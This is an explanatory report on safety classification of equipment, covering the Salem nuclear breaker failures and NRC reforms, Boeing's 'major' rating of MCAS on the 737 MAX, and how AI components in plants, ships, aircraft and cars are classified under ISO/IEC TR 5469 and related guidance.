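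Salem's work orders are good evidence that staff usually classified work correctly. Only about one in 450 had the wrong class, and even if every undocumented order was also wrong, about 99 percent were right. But an error rate counts a work order for a chart recorder the same as one for a shutdown breaker, so a low rate doesn't show that staff correctly classified the few components whose failure could defeat a vital function. Since a random sample can easily miss a single error, it is safer to check every component needed for a function as important as shutting down the reactor.

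Some of the reassurance also came from weak evidence. The operator resolved most of the deficiency reports by finding the right documents or confirming that the equipment had passed a test after maintenance. But Unit 1's breakers had also passed their tests after the January work, and they opened correctly in shutdowns on February 20, two days before the first failure. A successful test shows that a component worked that day, but it may not reveal that poor maintenance has left it likely to stick the following week.

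Commissioner Gilinsky was not convinced that the NRC had found the underlying causes. In a comment included in Palladino's letter, he objected that the documents used for the restart decision omitted some of the most important violations. Dircks was probably right that no other misclassification had done comparable harm. But the weaknesses behind the error, an uncontrolled list and the lack of an independent check, affected every component in the plant.

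The NRC fined the operator $850,000. According to the NRC's *Imposition of Civil Penalty*, the fine was for violating the licence's requirement that the breakers be operable and for not properly carrying out parts of the operator's quality assurance programme.

### Checking the corrected list

The operator reissued the master equipment list on March 12 with a new section that named whole systems. Its staff then checked the systems for emergency core cooling and reactor protection, the backup water supply to the steam generators, and the valves that seal the containment building. They confirmed that each component in the latest drawings of these systems was on the list with the right class. On March 24 the operator issued the checked list and ordered staff to discard all earlier editions.

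NRC staff first compared the systems section of the revised list with the Q-list, which should have covered the same systems. They found some discrepancies, which the operator corrected in a revision of April 5. The staff then sampled the component entries in the four groups to check whether the equipment was included and had the right class, and they found no errors.

The comparison with the Q-list would not have been enough to find the missing breakers, because both lists could have named the reactor protection system while one omitted some of its parts. The component sample could have revealed such an omission, but Dircks does not say how large it was, and it covered only entries the operator had just corrected. The operator promised to verify the remaining systems by May, and the NRC's staff accepted this as sufficient for a restart.

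New rules made a missing entry less dangerous. Staff classified work orders by system, and a part took the class of the component it belonged to unless the engineering department said otherwise in writing. Quality assurance staff had to review and stamp every work order marked as not safety-related before work began. Either rule could have stopped the January work orders. However, staff now also had to treat work on unimportant parts of a safety-related system as safety-related.

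Under the purchasing rules, a buyer could still treat an item as not safety-related without asking anyone if neither the item nor its system was on the list. Missing entries could therefore still put a component in the lowest class, but the operator would now have to omit both the component and its system.

### A letter to every plant

An NRC task force found that other plants also had weak control over their equipment lists, to varying degrees. In May 1983, R. Mattson of the NRC told the advisory committee's members that the agency would review each plant's programme for classifying equipment, to make sure that the class of a system was carried down to its components and their parts. This was understandable, because checking every list would have been an enormous job, but it meant that the NRC would be judging descriptions of the lists rather than the lists themselves.

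The NRC issued Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, on July 8, 1983. (An ATWS is a disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically.) Companies that operated reactors or had applied for an operating licence had 120 days to answer under oath. The letter covered reviews after unplanned shutdowns, the classification of equipment and handling of suppliers' information, testing after maintenance, and the reliability of the shutdown system. Work on the shutdown system had the highest priority, while most of the work on other safety-related systems, including their classification, had medium priority.

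Plants with breakers like Salem's also had to connect the shunt device to the automatic shutdown signal, a change that did not depend on anyone's list. In both Salem events, the shunt device opened the breakers when the operators used the manual switch. If the automatic signal had also gone to that device, it would probably have shut the reactor down in time, however the breakers were classified.

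On the classification of other safety-related equipment, each company had to describe five things, which the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (1989) lists:

- the criteria it used to identify components as safety-related;
- the list or other information system that recorded them;
- the way staff used that system to control maintenance, purchasing and other work;
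- the management checks that people prepared, maintained, validated and used the system according to approved procedures;
- the design checks and qualification tests that it specified when buying safety-related components.

An accurate answer from Salem to the fourth question would have exposed the uncontrolled list. The third might have produced a reassuring answer, because Salem had a sensible written rule about consulting the engineers, even though people did not follow it. Dircks found that Salem's programmes were basically sound but that the operator had failed to carry them out, which is hard to detect by reading a description of the programmes.

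### The review of H. B. Robinson

Carolina Power & Light sent its answer for the second unit at H. B. Robinson on November 7, 1983. The plant's Q-list covered components designed mainly to prevent or limit accidents that could endanger the public, and eight statements refined this definition. The plant's engineers decided what belonged on the list, and staff had to consult it before any maintenance, testing or design change. The company said it used audits to confirm that they did.

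A contractor, the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, reported in April 1987 that the company's answer was acceptable on all five points. The NRC reached the same conclusion in November 1989, six years after the company sent its answer.

The contractor reviewed only one company document, the 1983 answer, and assumed that supporting documents would be available for an audit. It did not compare the Q-list with the plant's drawings, or sample work orders to see whether staff had looked up the right class. At Salem, the NRC had at least sampled the list itself. The review is therefore evidence that the company had described a sensible system in 1983, but not that the list was accurate.

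In a request for clearance to collect the information, the NRC estimated that the requirements arising from Salem would take plants 50,233 hours a year. The NRC's *Issue 75*, a summary of the agency's response, says that the parts requiring action by plants were resolved when the agency issued the letter and two related bulletins. Here "resolved" means that the NRC had told plants what to do. It tracked their compliance separately.

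The review also left out a wider class of equipment. Generic Letter 83-28 said that classification programmes should cover components "important to safety" as well as those that met the legal definition of safety-related. But it did not require companies to describe how they handled the wider class, so the NRC did not review that part of the programme at H. B. Robinson or at another plant.

In a January letter to the industry, the NRC (1984) insisted that companies were responsible for quality assurance of this equipment too. It acknowledged that earlier licensing reviews had not checked whether companies' quality assurance programmes covered all of it, because the staff believed that normal industrial practice was good enough for most of it. That was probably true, but without those checks the NRC had no way to identify exceptions like the 372 components that the South Texas operator later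 found.

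## What happened when an aircraft maker classified its own new software function?

Boeing gave its 737 MAX a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing rated an unintended activation as "major", the middle of the five levels on the aviation severity scale, because it assumed that pilots would notice the movement and correct it within seconds. MCAS acted on false data in two crashes that killed all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019.

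### What MCAS did

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, certified the MAX in March 2017 as a modified version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. Boeing had fitted larger engines, further forward and higher up than before. In some manoeuvres, the engines tended to lift the nose when it was already high, which increased the risk of a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these were unsatisfactory, so it used software instead.

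*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how the MCAS software worked. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, passed a threshold, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle.

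On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew countered every push except the last few. The sensors on the Ethiopian flight differed by 59 degrees. That crew apparently cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as Boeing's procedure required, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest they later restored the power, and MCAS acted again.

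The same Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. They cut the power and landed safely after a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem. The procedure could work, but Boeing's rating assumed that the usual crew of two would carry it out promptly and without help.

### The assumptions behind "major"

A "major" failure may reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or increase their workload, but should not endanger the flight. Boeing gave this rating to MCAS moving the stabiliser by mistake, as far as the software allowed, in normal flight. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would:

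- readily recognise the movement and counter it with the ordinary controls;
- need no exceptional skill or strength to do so;
- immediately readjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the controls;
- follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. It also tested pilots in a simulator, but its engineers moved the simulated stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading. In the accidents, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts about speed and altitude. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first. Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the NTSB, said the crews did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

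The assumed response time was four seconds, with one to recognise the problem and three to react. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), JATR, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, traced the three-second figure to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The panel found no studies that supported the figure for modern aircraft. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event.

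In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. One pilot's result cannot show how long most pilots would take. But if six more seconds could move a failure from the middle of the severity scale to the top, Boeing had good reason to test response times with ordinary airline crews.

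The rating affected the design. Under the FAA's guidance, a single failure should not be able to cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have made it very hard to justify relying on one sensor. With a "major" rating, Boeing could omit comparing the aircraft's two sensors.

For rarer conditions outside normal flight, Boeing's assessment treated an MCAS failure as "hazardous", which usually limits its probability to one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance of the aircraft being in those conditions. The system itself could then fail with a probability of one in 10,000 and still meet the limit. JATR objected that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

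### More authority, the same class

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests it found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 it decided to extend the function. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit on each activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, the Seattle Times reported in 2019. The original version had required a second signal, high acceleration. Boeing removed that requirement because a low-speed stall can happen without high acceleration, and as a result a single faulty sensor could trigger the function.

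The change also made the pilots' response time more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have reached the old limit in just over two seconds, before the pilots were expected to respond. Reaching the new limit took more than nine seconds. The stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees if a pilot responded in four seconds, and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took 10 seconds.

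The investigators differ on whether Boeing reassessed the hazard. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had evaluated the extended function in a simulator and that the hazard class had not changed. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version after Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Both accounts could be true if Boeing repeated the simulator tests without updating the formal safety assessment. Boeing had decided against an update because it considered high speed the critical case.

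Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully correct each one. But using the switches to correct the movement allowed MCAS to start again five seconds later. If a crew corrected only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, five activations would leave the stabiliser 2.5 degrees out of position.

Boeing missed the danger in another analysis because it considered only the worst case, in which one angle-of-attack sensor failed completely while the other gave false readings. This was already catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis after adding MCAS, and it did not separately examine a single false reading, even though one sensor is much more likely to fail than two.

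The rules for modified aircraft also drew attention away from the sensors. They covered each change and the areas it affected, but the sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them. MCAS relied on their readings, however, so a false reading that had once produced only misleading indications could now also move the tail. JATR recommended that reviews also cover areas "affecting a change", which would have included the sensors.

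### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

US law allows the FAA to delegate tests, inspections and findings that a design meets the rules. Boeing has an Organization Designation Authorization, under which a unit of its employees makes such findings on the FAA's behalf. When JATR reviewed the system in 2019, the unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office had to oversee the unit and review the work the FAA had not delegated, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme.

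The FAA at first delegated about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too. Boeing employees therefore judged whether Boeing's assessment of MCAS met the rules.

The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, but important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. The summary also came too late to influence the design. Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed extension. The NTSB writes that the FAA approved the assumptions about pilots, but according to JATR, it could not assess them independently.

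The employees who acted for the FAA could also come under pressure from their employer. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. That year, one of these employees asked whether pilots could handle repeated MCAS activations and what a faulty sensor would do. Both problems later contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the employee did not report them to the FAA.

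### What Boeing told the FAA

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment". Its main evidence on MCAS is an email about a 2013 meeting. The email warned that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing staff planned to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also adjusts the stabiliser automatically. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with this plan.

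Boeing replied in September 2020 that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name over many years and had described it as new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing did not hide the function's existence from regulators, but say the company played down its importance. They also acknowledge that Boeing had no duty to disclose the 10-second simulator result.

JATR puts more weight on how Boeing presented the information. It found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but descriptions of it were scattered across many documents and went to separate groups. The certification documents would not have shown FAA engineers which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The panel did not see the contents of Boeing's briefings, so it could not rule out that some FAA staff had heard more.

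To question the class assigned to MCAS, the FAA's engineers needed to know that it relied on a single sensor, that it could move the stabilizer further than first planned, and how quickly pilots were assumed to respond. A regulator cannot judge how dangerous a component's failure would be if it knows only that the component exists.

In March 2016, the same month it decided to extend MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove the function from the pilots' operating manual, arguing that it worked only far outside normal flight. Boeing's classification of MCAS depended on pilots recognising the effects of a fault, but most of them had never heard of the system.

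### The case for delegation

Delegation gives a regulator access to expertise it could not afford to employ. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a travel blog post, compares roughly 400 FAA certification engineers with at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work, and the industry has an excellent safety record. JATR put the worldwide average over five years at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. It did not object to the amount of delegation itself, provided the FAA was adequately involved.

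FAA engineers might also have accepted Boeing's rating, because the four-second response came from the FAA's own guidance. JATR thought they would have looked more closely if they had understood MCAS, since Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. It thought a closer review would probably have led to a safer design. JATR's specialists were experienced, but nobody can test their judgement. The House committee's staff also describe cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, so returning a decision to the FAA does not guarantee a stricter one.

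The shortage of staff is a good reason to delegate the thousands of routine findings on an aircraft, but a much weaker reason to delegate the severity rating of a new function that can move the tail by itself. There are few such functions, so even an office with 24 engineers could keep those ratings for itself.

### Changes to the aircraft and the law

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and never to move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA (2021) listed the original design's single sensor and repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesign. The agency also had a board of independent experts evaluate the new software. The MAX returned to service in November 2020.

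Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf, and it prohibits managers from interfering with them. In August 2024 the FAA adopted a new rule on system safety assessments, based partly on an advisory group's 2001 proposals. Some of the reforms would apply to a function like MCAS however its maker classified it, but others depend on the classification.

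| Reform | What it requires | Does it depend on the severity rating? |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure (2020 act)** | The manufacturer tells the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail and any significant later changes | No |
| **Milestones (2020 act)** | The FAA checks at several stages whether changes have made a system new or unusual | No |
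| **Limits on delegation (2020 act)** | The FAA reviews assumptions about human behaviour before delegating findings on critical features | Yes: a critical feature is one whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic |
| **System safety rule (2024)** | No single failure may lead to a catastrophic result | Yes: the ban applies only to catastrophic results |

If a manufacturer wrongly rated a failure as "major" today, the 2024 rule alone would not prohibit a single-sensor design. The limits on delegation might have covered MCAS, because Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as hazardous in some conditions. The disclosure duty is the most useful of these reforms for catching a misclassification, because it depends on what a system does, which is much harder to dispute than how severe a failure would be.

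The FAA has since returned a different kind of authority to Boeing, the authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA had withdrawn this authority for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. According to View from the Wing, FAA officials tried to restore it in 2023, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so.

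In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years, and from September Boeing and FAA inspectors issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that their findings on production quality were comparable over eight months, and it returned the task fully to Boeing on July 20, 2026. The comparison is reasonable evidence that Boeing can check its own assembly work, but not that it rates hazards correctly, because an aircraft with the original MCAS could match its approved design perfectly.

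### Reopening a class after a design change

Boeing's rating was easier to defend for the first version of MCAS, which needed two signals to activate and could move the stabiliser only slightly. The 2012 simulator result was already a reason for doubt, but a faulty angle-of-attack sensor alone could not have triggered that version. By the time the FAA certified the aircraft, the function could move the stabiliser about four times as far in response to a single sensor, and Boeing still rated it "major".

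A class is therefore valid only for one version of a component and the conditions its assessors assumed. For MCAS, these included the range of speeds, the signals it needed, the limit on its movement and the time pilots had to respond. If the equipment list records these conditions beside each class, an engineer who changes one can see that the class needs to be reassessed. Without that record, a software change is easy to miss. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds by adding values to a software table, which nobody could have noticed by looking at the aircraft.

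Deciding which changes to report is harder, because a manufacturer will naturally concentrate on components in the higher classes. JATR recommended that manufacturers tell the FAA about every change in what a system does, as early as possible and regardless of its preliminary class. A small staff would then have more reports to read, many of them about trivial changes. But if manufacturers reported only changes to components already rated as dangerous, the FAA would not hear about a change that had just made a harmless component dangerous.

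## How is an AI component classified inside a plant, vehicle or aircraft?

MCAS was conventional software. Boeing's engineers chose its threshold, limit and five-second pause, and a reviewer with the right documents could have questioned each choice. A trained AI model has no such list of rules. Its developers choose examples and a training method, and training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model does.

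The usual steps for finding a safety class still work for such a model, because they depend on what a component is for and what happens if it fails. A system that stops a factory press when its camera detects a hand has the same safety function whether engineers wrote its rules or trained a neural network. The design and testing requirements that should follow from the class are harder to apply. Engineers developed them over decades for valves and ordinary programs, and a component that nobody fully specified cannot meet many of them.

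### Where the existing requirements fail

In ordinary safety engineering, testers check each component against a written description of what it must do. For a learned component, the training examples take the place of that description, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The examples are always incomplete, since nobody can collect every combination of, say, a camera image and a laser scan. Engineers have to assume that the model will respond sensibly to inputs between its examples.

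That assumption can fail in ways that are hard to notice. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The system would pass a test if the bears in the test pictures also stood in snow.

Corrections to a learned model are hard to isolate too. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), India's unchanged adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (January 2024), explains that engineers usually design a separate measure for each hazard and test the measures one at a time. A plant that replaces a relief valve, for example, does not have to retest its fire pumps. With a learned model, however, training examples added to deal with one hazard may change how the model handles another, so a developer that retrains a model has good reason to retest everything.

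Many software tests also lose their value when applied to a neural network. The strictest software standards require tests that exercise every part of a program's logic. In a typical neural network, nearly all the code runs on every input, so a test with a single picture of an empty road could satisfy much of that requirement while revealing almost nothing about how the network responds to pedestrians.

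Testers can still measure how often a learned component fails. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, they need about 3,000 tests without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000, they need about 300,000 such tests. But the result holds only if the tests resemble the conditions in which the component is used. The National Academies committee gives the example of a medical imaging system that was trained at a university hospital and may make errors more often at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

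The National Academies committee also compares a 5 percent error rate, which it calls excellent on a well-known image recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems can require. The comparison is loose because the error rate is per image, while aviation targets are usually per hour of operation. Still, the gap is so wide that the committee considers it essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

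### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies an AI component by how close it is to a safety function and how far engineers can show that it is dependable. The first of these is its "usage level". The examples below for A2, C and D come from TR 5469, and the others are illustrations.

| Usage level | Where the AI is used | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | Inside a safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network that stops a press when it detects a hand |
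| **A2** | Inside a safety system, without making decisions automatically | A model that diagnoses faults in the system |
| **B1** | Only while engineers develop the safety system, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that generates a shutdown program |
| **B2** | Only during development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | A tool that helps to design an alarm display |
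| **C** | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | AI that changes how often the safety system has to act |
| **D** | Outside the safety function, and separate enough to have no effect on it | AI confined to an isolated part of a computer |

The answer to the second question is the "technology class". In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing safety standards. A simple formula whose numbers they set by hand would usually qualify. In Class II, the existing standards leave gaps, but engineers can identify extra methods to fill them. In Class III, no known methods are enough to fill the gaps.

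One AI component can contain parts from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I while the network itself is in Class II or III. An equipment list with a single entry for "the AI" would not show the part that is hardest to assure separately from the rest.

At levels A1 to C, Class I components can follow existing standards, Class II components need additional requirements, and Class III components have no accepted route. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes. The AI may keep learning in service only at level D.

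A model that nobody knows how to assure is acceptable at level D but not at level C. This gives developers a reason to argue for level D, just as plant operators have a reason to argue for a lower safety class.

A usage level leaves out how bad a failure would be, so it is not a safety class. An A1 network might protect someone from a bruised finger or from being crushed. Designers still need an integrity level for the safety function, and TR 5469 states that the required level of safety is the same with or without AI.

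### Evidence for a Class II component

For Class II, TR 5469 recommends working from the hazard analysis to the data. For the factory press, engineers would ask:

- whether the data include every hazardous situation they identified, such as a hand partly hidden by a tool;
- whether the test data cover the reasonable variations of each situation, such as gloves and poor lighting;
- whether the test data are large and diverse enough;
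- whether the result stays the same when a picture changes in a way that a person would ignore.

The National Academies committee would have a separate team set its own data requirements and collect its own test data. If several teams independently reached similar requirements, that would be some evidence that the requirements were right. This resembles the blind reclassification that a nuclear reviewer could use to check an inherited equipment list.

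The committee also wants each learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unlike the training data. Designers can test the detector on unusual inputs that they kept out of training, but they cannot know before the system enters service whether those inputs are typical of the unusual inputs it will receive. Like an incomplete list of accidents, the tests cover only the situations someone thought of.

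TR 5469 offers guidance, and companies cannot certify a product against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements, with guidance and examples in two further parts. DIN's project entry for the first part, *Artificial intelligence*, says engineers would use it with existing functional safety standards. The comment period on a draft of the examples closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

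### A forecast of hydrogen leaks

While the new specification was still in draft, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) in Norway used the 2024 report to classify an AI system for hydrogen-fuelled ships. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* considers a leak in the closed compartment where the fuel line meets the ship's tank. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up 4 percent of the air. At that point a conventional emergency shutdown system closes the valves and stops the pumps.

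Ordinary sensors show only the current gas concentration, so the team added a forecast. Seven small neural networks estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of readings. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty range for each prediction, then forecasts how the gas will spread. If the forecast approaches the 4 percent limit, a display advises operators to slow the refuelling, start the ventilation or turn on sprinklers, and the operators decide whether to do so.

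Flehmig and colleagues classify the AI as level D, based on their own interpretation of TR 5469. The shutdown system has its own conventional logic and receives no input from the AI, so it would act at 4 percent even if the forecast showed no danger.

### Does advice to operators leave safety unaffected?

The automatic shutdown is a strong argument for level D because it would still work if the AI failed completely. It also closes the valves without human action, whereas Boeing's rating of MCAS depended on pilots reacting in time.

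But the forecast is meant to help operators prevent a shutdown, which is costly and disruptive. If it succeeds, the shutdown system has to act less often. TR 5469's example of level C is almost exactly this case, an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system.

Advice can affect the risk without changing the shutdown system. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten leaks a year would reach the limit if nobody intervened, and that the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands.

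| What operators rely on | Leaks they stop | Demands on the shutdown system | Uncontrolled leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary sensor readings** | 5 of 10 | 5 a year | Once in 200 years |
| **An accurate forecast** | 9 of 10 | 1 a year | Once in 1,000 years |
| **A forecast that is falsely reassuring** | None | 10 a year | Once in 100 years |

When the forecast is bad, the installation is less safe than it was without AI, because operators no longer react to readings that used to worry them. A reassuring forecast could also delay operators from triggering the emergency shutdown by hand before the automatic limit is reached, so the AI can affect the safety function through the operator.

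This model's errors make the concern more serious. Flehmig and colleagues had data from 32 tests, ten of them simulated, in a channel 5.8 metres long, and few involved large leaks. The networks severely underestimated leaks above one gram a second. The forecast depends on their estimate, so the system would underestimate the hazard when the leak was at its worst, as Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge. The design also fixes the estimate after ten seconds, so a crack that widened later could make the forecast too low.

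The complete system's forecasts were wrong by about 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen on average, a large error against a limit of 4 percent. The readings in the final tests averaged about 10 percent, well above the level that would have triggered the shutdown. The average error is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts are below 4 percent, where operators would use the advice.

The design relies on other safeguards. The display shows the uncertainty of each forecast, and operators are expected to act cautiously when it is high. In four tests that the model had not been trained on, its 95 percent ranges contained 99 percent of the readings, so the ranges were wide enough for those conditions. Two further components would reject corrupted sensor data and flag unfamiliar inputs, but nobody has built them yet. The paper describes the system as a proof of concept that is not ready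 for use on ships.

The AI and the shutdown system also share sensors. A sensor that reads too low could cause errors in both, so the forecast is not an independent second warning. The connection that copies the readings to the AI must not let a fault pass back to the shutdown system. Under the IAEA's rules for nuclear plants, the device that isolates the two systems would belong in the higher of their two safety classes.

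Three Mile Island gives reason to doubt that advice is harmless, because the misleading control-room light there only informed the operators. Under the IAEA's method, the hydrogen display would probably need its own safety category if operating procedures required staff to act on it.

Level D fairly describes how the AI relates to the automatic shutdown, but level C fits the installation as a whole better. The developers could strengthen the case for D by showing that the shutdown system is reliable enough to handle every leak without the forecast, and by basing the rules for manual shutdown on sensor readings alone. The equipment list would have to record both conditions, because a later change to the operating procedure could undo them.

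### A simple monitor around a complex component

Separating the hydrogen forecast from the shutdown system is an example of a common design. Engineers assign the safety function to a simple component that they can assure to a high class, and the complicated task to an AI component in a low class. Slovenia's rule on computer-based reactor protection follows similar reasoning.

The simple component can take several forms. TR 5469 describes a monitor that switches to a conventional back-up when it detects a problem, and a "safety cage" that keeps the AI's output within fixed limits. The redesigned MCAS has a similar limit. Designers can also have several AI models vote, but models trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

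*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a robot that patrols a nuclear storage site, supervised by a controller with three states. The controller slows the robot if radiation passes one threshold, and if it passes a higher one, the robot stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. However complicated the robot's navigation is, the controller needs only a dose reading and the two thresholds. Because it has so few states, engineers can use mathematical methods to check every sequence of events in a model of the controller, which they could not do for a large neural network.

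This design works best when the system has a safe state that is easy to reach. The robot can stop, although it then stands in high radiation until someone fetches it. A car on a motorway cannot always stop safely, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. The monitor of a moving machine must also act early enough to overcome the machine's momentum.

The monitor also has to recognise danger without the AI's help. A dose meter can do that for radiation. But if a car's vision system overlooks a pedestrian, a monitor that checks only speed and steering will not detect the error. The designers could give the monitor its own camera and trained model, but then it would have the same problems as the component it supervises. The National Academies committee says that detectors that determine whether a car is within the conditions it was designed for will also make errors if they use machine learning.

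Engineers can set the limits so loosely that dangerous outputs get through, or so tightly that the monitor in effect controls the machine and the AI adds little.

Even a very good monitor may not make up for an unreliable AI component. Suppose the AI proposes a dangerous action once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 100,000 of these actions. If the failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once every 100 million hours, which is ten times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure in a large aircraft. The AI component's low class is therefore valid only while its error rate is low enough for the monitor to keep the combined rate within the limit, and someone has to keep measuring that error rate.

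A person is usually a weaker monitor. TR 5469 warns that human supervision may not reduce the risk enough and can add to it. In its example, a driver who does not know the road is icy cannot understand why the automated car is driving so cautiously, and takes over.

### Nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators have published principles for AI but no separate safety classes. In a joint paper in September 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators advised developers to consider how serious a failure of the AI would be and how independently the AI acts. Abeywickrama and colleagues summarise the paper's recommendations as modularity, risk management, secure design and continuous oversight. The paper is not binding, so an AI component in a British plant would still go into Class 1, 2 or 3 under the ordinary scheme.

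Modularity is the recommendation that affects classification most directly, because an operator can put a monitor and a trained model in different classes only if they are separate enough that a fault in one won't spread to the other.

In April 2025 Verma and Williams described the NRC's AI strategic plan as the most significant guidance in the sector, but found that regulators had taken few concrete measures. The 2023 plan has a scale of autonomy that runs from AI that helps a person decide to AI that acts without human intervention. The NRC meant the scale to help it judge how much regulatory attention an application might need.

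An AI component's autonomy is a poor measure of its importance to safety. The hydrogen forecast would be near the bottom of a scale of autonomy because people make every decision, yet a wrong forecast could matter a great deal. A fully autonomous robot that sweeps an empty corridor would be at the top. The three regulators' joint paper recognises that a regulator needs to know both how independently the AI acts and what would happen if it were wrong.

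### Aircraft and cars

The aviation software standard DO-178C calls for engineers to trace each piece of code back to a written requirement, but nobody can do that for the numbers in a neural network. In 2019 the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began jointly developing a process standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 or ED-324.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance that sorts AI by the division of work between people and machines. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI works in a team with a person, and Level 3 AI is advanced automation. The 2024 edition covers Levels 1 and 2. In that edition, EASA said it expected to limit the use of machine learning in components that need the highest levels of assurance, because too little was known about the technology. EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications in November 2025.

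The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which change in service. A class is valid for one version of a component, so the developer of a model that changes every day would in principle have to confirm its class every day. TR 5469 avoids this problem by allowing such learning only at level D.

Carmakers have more published guidance. ISO 26262 sets a function's integrity level, but it deals with faults, and a learned component can cause harm without one. A camera and its software may work as designed and still fail to recognise a person carrying a mattress. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these hazards, which arise when a system meets a situation beyond its capabilities. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adds techniques for AI and the evidence needed to argue that the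 whole system is safe. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

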